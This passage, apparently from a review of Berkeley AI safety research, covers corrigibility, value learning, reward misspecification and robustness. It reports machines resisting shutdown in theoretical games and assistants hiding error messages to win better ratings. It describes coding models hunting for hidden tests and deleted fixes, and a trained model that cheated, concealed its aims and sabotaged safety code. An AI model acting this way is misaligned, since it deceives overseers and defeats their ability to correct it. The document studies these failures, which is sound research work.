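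*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which had funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, constructs a failure that this test would miss. A system is corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it or shut it down. In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about θ, but by its calculation the risky action is better than stopping at either value, so it takes that action even when the human orders it to shut down.

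Forcing the robot to obey the shutdown command works only until the robot finds a way to avoid the situation in which the button works. Carey then tried adding a reward for accepting shutdown. If the added reward is large, even a robot with the correct reward function switches itself off. If it exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have received, the robot will still avoid the button for any small gain, such as reusing the button's parts.

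Carey imagined a robot that passes the trial-period test even though it cannot tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts the human's choices perfectly during the test, then performs the bad action every time. He concluded that shutdown should depend on a small, separately verified module. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, accepts his point that badly specified uncertainty can leave a system incorrigible.

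Russell's answer is that a machine should never rule out the truth. In a written exchange with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the blog Astral Codex Ten published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), he wrote that a machine can become certain of a very bad objective only if its designers gave every other objective a probability of zero. This is correct Bayesian reasoning. But Carey had already objected that no one can compute over every possible set of values, so real systems will rely on approximations that may contain mistakes. Carey's games don't show how common such mistakes would be.

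### Drawing the wrong lesson from what people do

Steinhardt, who would later lead one of the empirical groups, questioned the second premise before either of these papers appeared. In February 2017, he and Owain Evans, who builds models of how people make decisions, published the essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They considered the method promising overall, but worried that machine learning is good at predicting things that can be observed, such as actions, while no one observes values directly. An algorithm can predict a person's actions well and still be wrong about why she takes them.

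The machine may be wrong about which actions a person could have taken or did take. If it assumes that someone could have done something that was impossible for her, it may conclude that she strongly prefers not to do it. Recognising actions is also difficult. In a video of two co-pilots, an important action may be a nod or a slight nudge of the controls. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about his values. A program that labels actions in video either counts the blow as an action or doesn't, and the learning algorithm cannot check that label because it never observes the pilot's mental processes. Records of what people do on computers are cleaner, but they leave out people who rarely use computers and reveal little about preferences for physical activities.

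The algorithm may also misjudge what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew this infers that she wanted a walk. If someone takes a drug that doesn't work, the algorithm may not be able to tell whether he believes in it, picked up the wrong bottle or likes the side effects. It may also infer that a person who keeps forgetting her passwords enjoys resetting them.

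In one simulation from the essay, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After she has waited six days, an algorithm that assumes she chooses almost optimally assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she completes it, the estimate returns roughly to where it began, because the algorithm now attributes all her behaviour to random noise. Steinhardt and Evans also tried a model that allowed for people giving extra weight to immediate drawbacks, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

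Long-term plans cause a further problem. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. An algorithm that models her as enjoying boredom predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. One that identifies her goal could score lower if it gets a few details wrong, so choosing the more accurate predictor may mean choosing the wrong account of her values. The mistake matters when a short cut appears, because the first algorithm predicts that she will carry on with the boring work. Suitable data are also scarce. Companies mostly have brief records of many people, and even when they follow one person for years, they may see a student reading course notes online but not the exam she was preparing for.

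The hardest case is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if he had access to a treatment guaranteed to work. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, so more observations of the same kind won't refute it. Yet most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that choices people make after careful reflection may be better evidence of their values, but they say that turning this into a safe, practical algorithm is an unsolved problem.

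### Can a machine learn people's biases?

Rohin Shah, then a Berkeley doctoral student, republished the essay in a series on value learning. He commented that the shortage of long-term data would not matter if an algorithm had data on what a person would do in every situation. Such data would resolve the problem with the student's exam, but Bob's case would remain difficult.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, then tried the obvious remedy of learning how a person plans at the same time as what she wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. If the algorithm may also choose the planner, any behaviour fits any reward function, because one possible planner ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. Even a perfectly rational person behaves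 exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst actions for getting it.

Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that people are close to rational or that the algorithm already knows the rewards for some of the tasks. They tested the idea on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator moving around a grid. Some were short-sighted or overconfident, and half of the 12 acted with random noise. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a robot obtained by planning with the reward function it had inferred.

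| How the algorithm models the demonstrator | Optimal demonstrator | Same demonstrator with noise | Average over all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, assumes optimal behaviour | 87.3% | 8.5% | 67.0% |
| Neural network, assumes noisy rationality | 73.9% | 90.7% | 79.7% |
| Neural network, learns how demonstrators plan, with some rewards known | 86.9% | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behaviour | 98.1% | 8.7% | 71.9% |

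Shah and colleagues found that learning a demonstrator's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. They still called their findings mixed, because replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. Their table supports this for demonstrators without noise, but with noise the exact planner sometimes failed almost completely. The experiments involved no real people.

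Some mistakes in a robot's model of a person are harmless. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the person's orders most probable, acts the same way even if it misjudges how noisy her choices are. The misjudgement multiplies all the weights by the same number, which doesn't change their ranking of actions. This guarantee doesn't hold for a robot that also uses a prior. Irrationality can even be informative if the robot models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever reward she prefers, while an optimist risks falling in and heads for the reward she values more, which reveals her preference.

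Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a mathematical framework for working out exactly which errors each standard human model can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) then found that very mild errors, such as a slightly wrong discount rate, can lead to very large mistakes in the inferred reward. This result doesn't establish how often such mistakes occur, but it means that a designer can't assume a nearly correct human model will produce a nearly correct reward function.

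### Raters who see only part of what happened

A model of a person must also account for what that person saw. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything the system did, but an AI assistant may browse websites or run software out of their sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, 2024) analyses what happens when this assumption is false. In the paper's model, raters see some of the evidence, form a belief about what happened and rate the result they expect, so training rewards whatever looks best to them.

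Suppose an assistant fails to install some software. It can show the error message, which is worth −5 to the user, or hide it, which is worth −6. A user who sees no message might think there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure and an 80 per cent chance that the assistant left the system alone, which would be worth 0. She then values seeing no message at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2 and rates it above seeing the error message. Hiding the message gets the better rating unless she thinks a hidden failure is more than 83 per cent likely.

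Lang and colleagues define two faults, deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the assistant makes raters overestimate its results more than they would under the best policy, and gets a better score for it. In overjustification, the assistant gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, like a doctoral student who spends a whole supervision meeting proving that last week's work got done. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, RLHF produces at least one of these faults whenever the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best. As evidence from real language models, they cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which Steinhardt co-wrote.

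The natural remedy is to give the algorithm a model of what the rater could see and what she believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it produced the best policy in three, one of them by what they consider luck. In the fourth, the ratings were consistent with several reward functions, including some that favour hiding errors. Even a correct human model can therefore be insufficient to determine what people want. When the ratings leave no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result, which is more reassuring than the finding about inverse reinforcement learning. But the proof assumes that raters hold beliefs about the full course of events, which Lang and colleagues concede is unrealistic in a complex setting. They also describe RLHF as a special case of assistance, so the same problem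 applies to CHAI's own method.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Yudkowsky's objection concerns the third premise. He argues that uncertainty makes a machine defer only for a while. The off-switch game leaves out the machine's option to resist shutdown, keep learning about people until more evidence isn't worth the effort, and then act on what it has learned. The Astral Codex Ten post illustrates this with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People have some influence over the machine until it learns that the colour is red, after which it has no further use for them.

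A less extreme machine can fail in the same way. Suppose it assigns a 99 per cent probability to an action being worth +10 and a 1 per cent probability to it being worth −10, and the person supervising it makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it acts. If the action turns out to be harmful, the person loses 10. If the machine had waited, she would have had a 95 per cent chance of stopping it, so her average loss would have been 0.5. Acting without waiting is the better policy only if the machine is right more than 95 per cent of the time when it assigns a probability of 99 per cent. The machine cannot check this by repeating the calculation, because the calculation relies on the same beliefs.

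Russell replied that continuing to observe people is an action. If it is certain to be harmless, there is nothing to object to. If it might do harm, perhaps because the machine is blocking a railway line, the machine can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to let them decide. He added that a machine whose learned objective was 0.1 per cent off would still give people at least 99.9 per cent of the benefit they could have had, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also argued that finding a method for learning human values is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is more useful than trying to guess the root of a trillion-digit number.

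Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values would be simpler than a full description of them, but he thought any rule people currently know how to write would settle on something far from human values. The machine could also foresee the point at which it would have learned enough, and resist shutdown now to get there. Nobody would need to switch the machine off if the rule were perfect, but if the rule lacked one important line of code, the machine would not let anyone add it.

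According to the post, Yudkowsky's objection holds if a machine can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct, and Russell's replies hold otherwise. Russell's 99.9 per cent figure doesn't settle whether this can happen, because it measures the error by how well people fare when the machine pursues the wrong objective. Using the figure therefore assumes that the error has little effect, and the work on mild misspecification gives a reason to doubt that.

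### Which objections still stand

The 2022 post also complained that nobody knew how to make modern AI systems play assistance games at all. That complaint is much weaker now that Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero has done so, in 2025. However, the people who tested it were only copying a blueprint, and people like Bob remain as difficult as they were in 2017.

Newer theoretical work also shows a limit on what a machine can learn from someone who acts as if it weren't there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if an action is optimal for two goals, a machine that observes it may remain uncertain which goal is the true one, however rational it assumes the person to be. For example, a cook might reach for an onion, which is the only sensible first step for soup and one of two equally good first steps for curry. A robot that began 90 per cent sure of curry would raise its estimate for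 soup only from 10 to about 18 per cent, and would go on making curry. Their remedy, in which the person acts in order to teach the machine, requires an even more specific assumption about how people behave.

Preferences may also go missing from a machine's model after its designers have finished. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a system that modifies itself to score well on a narrow measure could discard the concepts it needs to represent consent or harm. It would then treat people's corrections about consent or harm as noise. The paper supports this with theory and illustrative results but does not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

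Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to any machine whose prior or human model might be wrong, which for now means any machine that people could build. Researchers also have not settled when a machine should disobey. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that machines should be able to make the right decision for themselves, but that operators should sometimes be able to reject a machine's refusal because the machine may be mistaken. Carey's separate shutdown module would give operators that power even over a machine with false beliefs. He thought this design feasible, but left open how to remove the machine's incentive to avoid the shutdown button.

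## A wrong reward function: inferring the right one or measuring the damage

Engineers generally write a reward function themselves or train one on ratings, and it usually leaves something out. Both Berkeley programmes have studied this problem, which is called reward misspecification. In 2017, a CHAI team studied how a robot could use a faulty reward to infer the one its designer meant. In 2022, a team that included Steinhardt deliberately gave agents faulty rewards and measured what happened as the agents became more capable.

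### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, programming a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, and would prefer it to stay off the grass. The reward she writes works in those conditions. Then the robot reaches lava, which she never thought about. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight in.

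Their proposal is that the robot should treat the reward as an observation about what Alice wants, which she made with a particular place in mind. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by her own real standards, in the environment she is designing for:

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(v))

Here M is the environment Alice had in mind, v is the list of weights she wrote down, and w is the list that reflects what she actually wants. φ(v) counts what a robot following v meets on average in M, such as four squares of dirt and one of grass. Multiplying those counts by w and adding them up gives Alice's true opinion of the trip. β is how good the robot takes her to be at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

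P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written instead. Since M contains no lava, the lava count is zero whichever reward she writes, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). The robot therefore learns something about how Alice feels about grass, but its belief about lava does not change.

That ignorance doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it has ten moves and earns the value of each square it lands on. The target, where it can stay, is worth 1 and dirt is worth 0.1, as in one of the team's experiments. The direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, which leaves six moves on the target. The detour crosses six squares of dirt and leaves four moves there. Suppose the robot also thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −5, 0 or +5.

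| Route | Lava is −5 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.3 | 6.3 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Detour | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

A robot that maximises its average reward takes the direct route, as the literal-minded robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it draw a sample of possible weights from its belief and pick the route with the highest worst-case reward across that sample, which is the detour. This caution is an extra decision by the designers and doesn't follow from value uncertainty, because in an assistance game a robot with nothing more to learn does best by maximising the average.

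Caution can also reduce reward. If lava turns out to be worth +5, the detour loses 6.7. The paper's example is a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid as carefully as it avoids lava. With these numbers, a robot that could ask Alice before setting off would average 7.4. The team expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to handling misspecified objectives.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point for the feature counts. Shifting every route's counts by the same amount doesn't change how the routes rank by average reward, but it can change which route has the best worst case. The team compared three reference points, and the average counts from the training environment worked best. With that choice, an uncertain robot tries to match what it would have met in training. The team thought this worked because their test maps resembled the training map, and that the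 right choice would vary with the situation.

They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In one version, two sets of sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but on lava one set indicated the target and the other indicated grass. The literal robot could head for lava by mistake. The cautious robot couldn't tell which sensors Alice's reward referred to, so it went to a target that both sets indicated.

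In the hardest version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and no lava indicator. Alice's reward came from a regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

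No people took part, and a formula simulated Alice. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method also requires the robot to know the reward the designer wrote, the set she chose it from, how it would behave under each reward in that set, and her environment. If Alice considered lava and deliberately gave it a weight of zero, a robot that assumes she overlooked it will ignore her decision. This is again the problem of a wrong human model, here a model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of her mistakes is simple, and that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward.

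### Giving agents faulty rewards on purpose

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) mention the lava experiments among earlier work on small grids and note that hardly anyone had systematically studied when reward hacking occurs. They used four existing simulators. In the traffic simulator, a trained policy drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulator, the policy tightens or loosens restrictions in a city modelled on Austin, Texas, and has access to test results but not true infections. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river. In the glucose simulator, it doses insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes.

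For these tasks they wrote nine faulty rewards, or proxies, each paired with a "true" reward that the agent never saw in training. A proxy may give the right considerations the wrong weights, use a different quantity to stand for the same idea (an ontological error, in the paper's terms), or measure the right thing in too small an area.

| Task | How the proxy is wrong | Kind of error | True reward fell as models grew | Sudden shift |
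|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises illness too little | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
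| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, bigger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at some size, a change they call a phase transition.

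The clearest case is a motorway merge where the proxy is average speed. Small networks learn to merge a car into the traffic, which slows the others a little. Larger ones park it on the slip road. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges and every car then travels at 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it never moves and the other 20 travel at 30, the average is 28.6. The proxy therefore rates the second outcome higher, even though the people in the parked car never reach their destination. An engineer extrapolating from the smaller networks' results would have had no warning of this.

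The researchers also varied three kinds of capability other than network size. Traffic agents with finer control of acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In the COVID simulator, giving the agent better information through more testing slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one. The table lists that proxy as harmless because network size had no such effect, so the five-out-of-nine figure depends partly on which kind of capability is varied. The figure also isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail, since the researchers picked the proxies.

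Pan and colleagues also chose the true rewards. In the glucose task, the larger networks kept the patient safer but used more insulin. They count this as a failure because their true reward is expected cost, from the viewpoint of a patient who can't easily afford treatment. They put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger network's extra insulin still cost more than it saved. Many patients would choose the larger network. The experiment precisely measures the gap between two stated objectives, but it can't establish which one the patient holds, which is the question CHAI starts from.

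A designer could check a proxy on ordinary behaviour, find that it tracked the real goal, and still get reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of each agent, once very early in training and once at the agent's highest proxy score. The correlation was lower at the later point but still strongly positive in most cases. It was negative only for the average-speed proxy at the merge.

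For engineers who can't observe the true reward, they proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. The simplest approach is to run the unknown policy and measure at intervals how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

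Each of the three detectors that Pan and colleagues reported did well on some subtasks and badly on others. The one based on the average Hellinger distance scored 88.9 per cent on a traffic bottleneck but 55.4 per cent on the average-speed proxy. Another, based on the range of that distance, scored 88.1 per cent on COVID but 57.1 per cent on the proxy that measures speed near the merge. Each of the five subtasks had only 10 to 23 policies, which one author had labelled, so small differences between detectors mean little. An agent trained against a detector might also learn to evade it, and Pan and colleagues say detectors would need to withstand this.

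### A theorem tested on the same simulators

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same observation about correlation to define reward hacking. The definition relies on a base policy, which is an ordinary way of doing the task, such as typical human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

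The definition handles some cases better than earlier attempts did. It excludes the exact opposite of the true reward, which would give terrible results if optimised but which nobody would call a proxy. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy fitted only rescaled copies of the true reward. The new definition lets the proxy and the true reward differ without limit in situations the base policy never reaches, such as a car parked for ever on a slip road.

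The main theorem gives a lower limit on how much true reward a new policy gains:

(gain in true reward) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

The gains are relative to the base policy, r is the correlation, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The last term, χ², measures how far the new policy shifts towards situations and actions that were rare under the base policy. If the new policy spends half its time on something that takes up 1 per cent of the base policy's time, χ² is about 24.

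If r = 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations, a χ² of 4 makes the last term 1.2, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.3/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. A χ² of 9 makes the last term 1.8, so the lower limit is negative and the policy may be worse than the base. Staying with the base policy gives a lower limit of zero. A policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore can't do worse than the base, though in some environments it isn't guaranteed to do better.

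In practice this means training on the proxy minus a penalty for straying from the base policy. RLHF already has such a penalty, but it is usually the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like theirs in general. In the glucose simulator, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks nearly identical to the base policy action by action, but over a day the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Their algorithm instead trains a second network to distinguish the situations the new policy visits from those the base policy visits, and uses its output to set the penalty.

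Three of the five test environments (traffic, COVID and glucose) come from Pan and colleagues' paper. The other two are a gridworld about watering tomatoes and an RLHF task with a language model. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
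|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Training on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy in every case. The new penalty prevented this, and it recovered about 85 per cent of the improvement available from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only 11 per cent in COVID. For a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, comparing situations is the same as comparing actions, so the RLHF row compares only χ² with KL. The gain from χ² is small, but one of the five KL runs hacked its reward, and judges preferred that run's replies to the base model's only 12 per cent of the time. The "true" reward in that row is a larger learned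 model, and the team found that an agent could hack it too.

Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. A real designer can't see the true reward and doesn't know r either. The choice of strength matters a great deal in traffic, where a quarter of the best strength gave −54.35. Too strong a penalty did far less damage. The strength given by the theorem is never above σ_P, which a designer can measure, and at σ_P the traffic result was −1.85, still better than the base.

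This comes close to testing CHAI's theory on the empirical groups' tasks, but with some qualifications. Laidlaw and Dragan both have ties to CHAI, but the paper lists only Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department as their affiliation. They also reversed the rewards in Pan and colleagues' glucose task, so that health risk is the true reward and the proxy favours saving money on insulin. And the method leaves out CHAI's central idea, because the agent has no beliefs about what anyone wants. It pursues a fixed proxy, with a limit on how far it may depart from a base policy. Like the robot in Lavaland, it stays near what its designers had in mind and will miss a good option that the base policy never tries.

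### Reward hacking in current models

Developers now train language models on large numbers of automatically graded tasks, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. Like average speed, a grader is a proxy. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave current coding models hard, unseen problems in an environment built to keep the answers from them. Nearly every model tried to find the answers instead of solving the problems. They searched the project's history for the official fix, recovered deleted material from the version-control system's internal storage, and searched the file system for hidden tests. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems. The paper attributes this behavior to earlier training environments that leaked their answers. That is an interpretation, because the experiment observed the models only after training. The experiment didn't cover OpenAI's GPT models or the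 Qwen family.

Reward hacking rates vary widely between models and tests. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In more recent tests by the security company Gray Swan, covering 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself, though it developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia, which also makes models.

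Pan and colleagues suggested that reward hacking would become more pronounced as developers scaled up, unless someone took countermeasures. The low rates for some of the latest models don't refute this, because companies train against cheating and their models differ in much besides capability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rightly declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models. It gives more weight to a comparison within one family, in which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 per cent, far below that of R1-Zero, the version with extra reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training matters, though the evidence comes from a single pair of models. Pan and colleagues' experiments are better suited to testing the effect of scale, because they hold the task fixed and change one thing at a time, but their largest networks were tiny by present standards.

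In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty only on single replies. They expected it to differ from the usual penalty once models acted over many steps with tools, as these coding models do.

Cheating on graded tasks may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat and also began to hide its aims and sabotage code for the safety study itself. Telling the model during training that cheating was forbidden made this worse, while telling it that cheating was allowed greatly reduced it. This loosely resembles Lavaland, in that what the model learned from a reward depended on the context in which it received it.

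A later Anthropic experiment found a narrower effect. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated freely on other graded tasks but, like an ordinary version, refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It stopped refusing when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible to it.

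## Robustness and security: what a failure under attack is taken to show

A system can have exactly the right reward and still fail because it misjudges its situation. In Steinhardt's 2019 overview, this is a fault in the system's beliefs P, not its values U. Distribution shift can cause such a failure without anyone intending it, for example when a shop replaces its cameras or a company starts selling its product in a new country. In an adversarial attack, someone searches for inputs that the system gets wrong. Ordinary software security is a separate problem, because an intruder who takes over the computer a model runs on doesn't need to fool the model.

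Distribution shift and attack require different measurements. Let ℓ(x) be 1 if a classifier gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise. The relevant measure for shift is the average of ℓ(x) over the new data, while for an attack it is the largest value of ℓ(x) over all the inputs the attacker can produce. A classifier that fails on one input in a million has an almost perfect average, but an attacker who tries a million random inputs has a 63 per cent chance of finding a failure, and one who searches intelligently may need far fewer. According to the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), researchers can also define the adversarial problem precisely, whereas robustness to shift is more abstract.

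Hendrycks, Song and Steinhardt studied distribution shift together, and Song's group also works on software security. CHAI contributed an attack on programs that play the board game Go.

### Pictures unlike the training data

By 2020, researchers had proposed several ways to make image classifiers cope with shift, and their experiments disagreed about which ones worked. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, put much of the confusion down to test sets that changed several things at once. Song and Steinhardt were both co-authors. The team built four new test sets:

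- ImageNet-Renditions has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other likenesses of 200 kinds of object. The classifiers had learned these objects from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.
- StreetView StoreFronts asks what kind of business a shop front belongs to. The training pictures came from North America in 2019, and each test set changes only the country, the year or the camera.
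- DeepFashion Remixed varies how large, how hidden and how zoomed-in an item of clothing is, and the angle of the picture.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs that are blurred by accident. It checks whether results on artificially spoiled pictures carry over to real ones.

They then tested four remedies: larger models, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of a picture), pretraining on more data, and data augmentation (training on distorted copies of the pictures). Their own augmentation method, DeepAugment, passes each picture through a second network and randomly disturbs that network's workings, so the picture comes out strange but recognisable. The table shows, in simplified form, whether they found that each remedy clearly helped.

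| Remedy | Artificial corruptions | Real blur | Renditions | Clothing | Shop fronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Self-attention | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not tested |
| Data augmentation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not tested |

No remedy helped in every case. A standard classifier got 7.9 per cent of ordinary photographs wrong and 63.9 per cent of renditions. The best combination of augmentations cut the error rate on renditions to 53.2 per cent, still more than half. On shop fronts, pictures from an older camera hardly changed the error rate, but pictures from France raised it from 27.2 to 56.7 per cent, and the best augmentation only brought it down to 55.4.

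These results also bore on three broader hypotheses. The gains on renditions supported the hypothesis that classifiers rely too much on texture, but texture couldn't explain the failure in France. The results on blurry photographs counted against the idea that success on artificial corruptions doesn't help predict performance under real shifts. The hypothesis that accuracy on familiar data determines accuracy on unfamiliar data held for clothing but not for renditions.

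The choice of measure can also mislead. Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from pictures altered to fool it, gave the smallest gap in error rates between photographs and renditions, but mainly because the error rate on photographs rose to 25.1 per cent. The error rate on renditions also rose slightly.

A model pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures had an error rate of 24.2 per cent on renditions, compared with 57.5 per cent for the same model trained without them. Instagram is full of art, so Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had become more robust or had seen such pictures before. The classifiers are long out of date, but this problem has become more common and applies to any model whose training data nobody can inspect.

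### Software flaws as a test of AI agents

In Song's security work, the AI system attacks ordinary programs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce known vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker might exploit.

The tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on random inputs and saves the ones that cause crashes. OSS-Fuzz rechecks each program daily, so it detects when a saved input no longer causes a crash. The team searched the last day's changes for the one that fixed the flaw. That gave them the faulty code, the repaired code and an input that crashes only the faulty version. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turned the developers' note about the fix into a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. After removing vague and duplicate cases, the team had 1,507 tasks from 188 projects. The median project has about 387,000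 lines of code.

In the main task, an agent receives the description and the faulty code, and must write an input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one. Checks built into both versions catch errors such as reading beyond the end of a block of memory, so no person or model has to judge the answer. Relying on these checks limits CyberGym mostly to memory errors in C and C++ programs. Two easier levels add the location of the crash or the fix itself. At the hardest level, which withholds the description, an agent using GPT-4.1 reproduced the target flaw in only 3.5 per cent of tasks.

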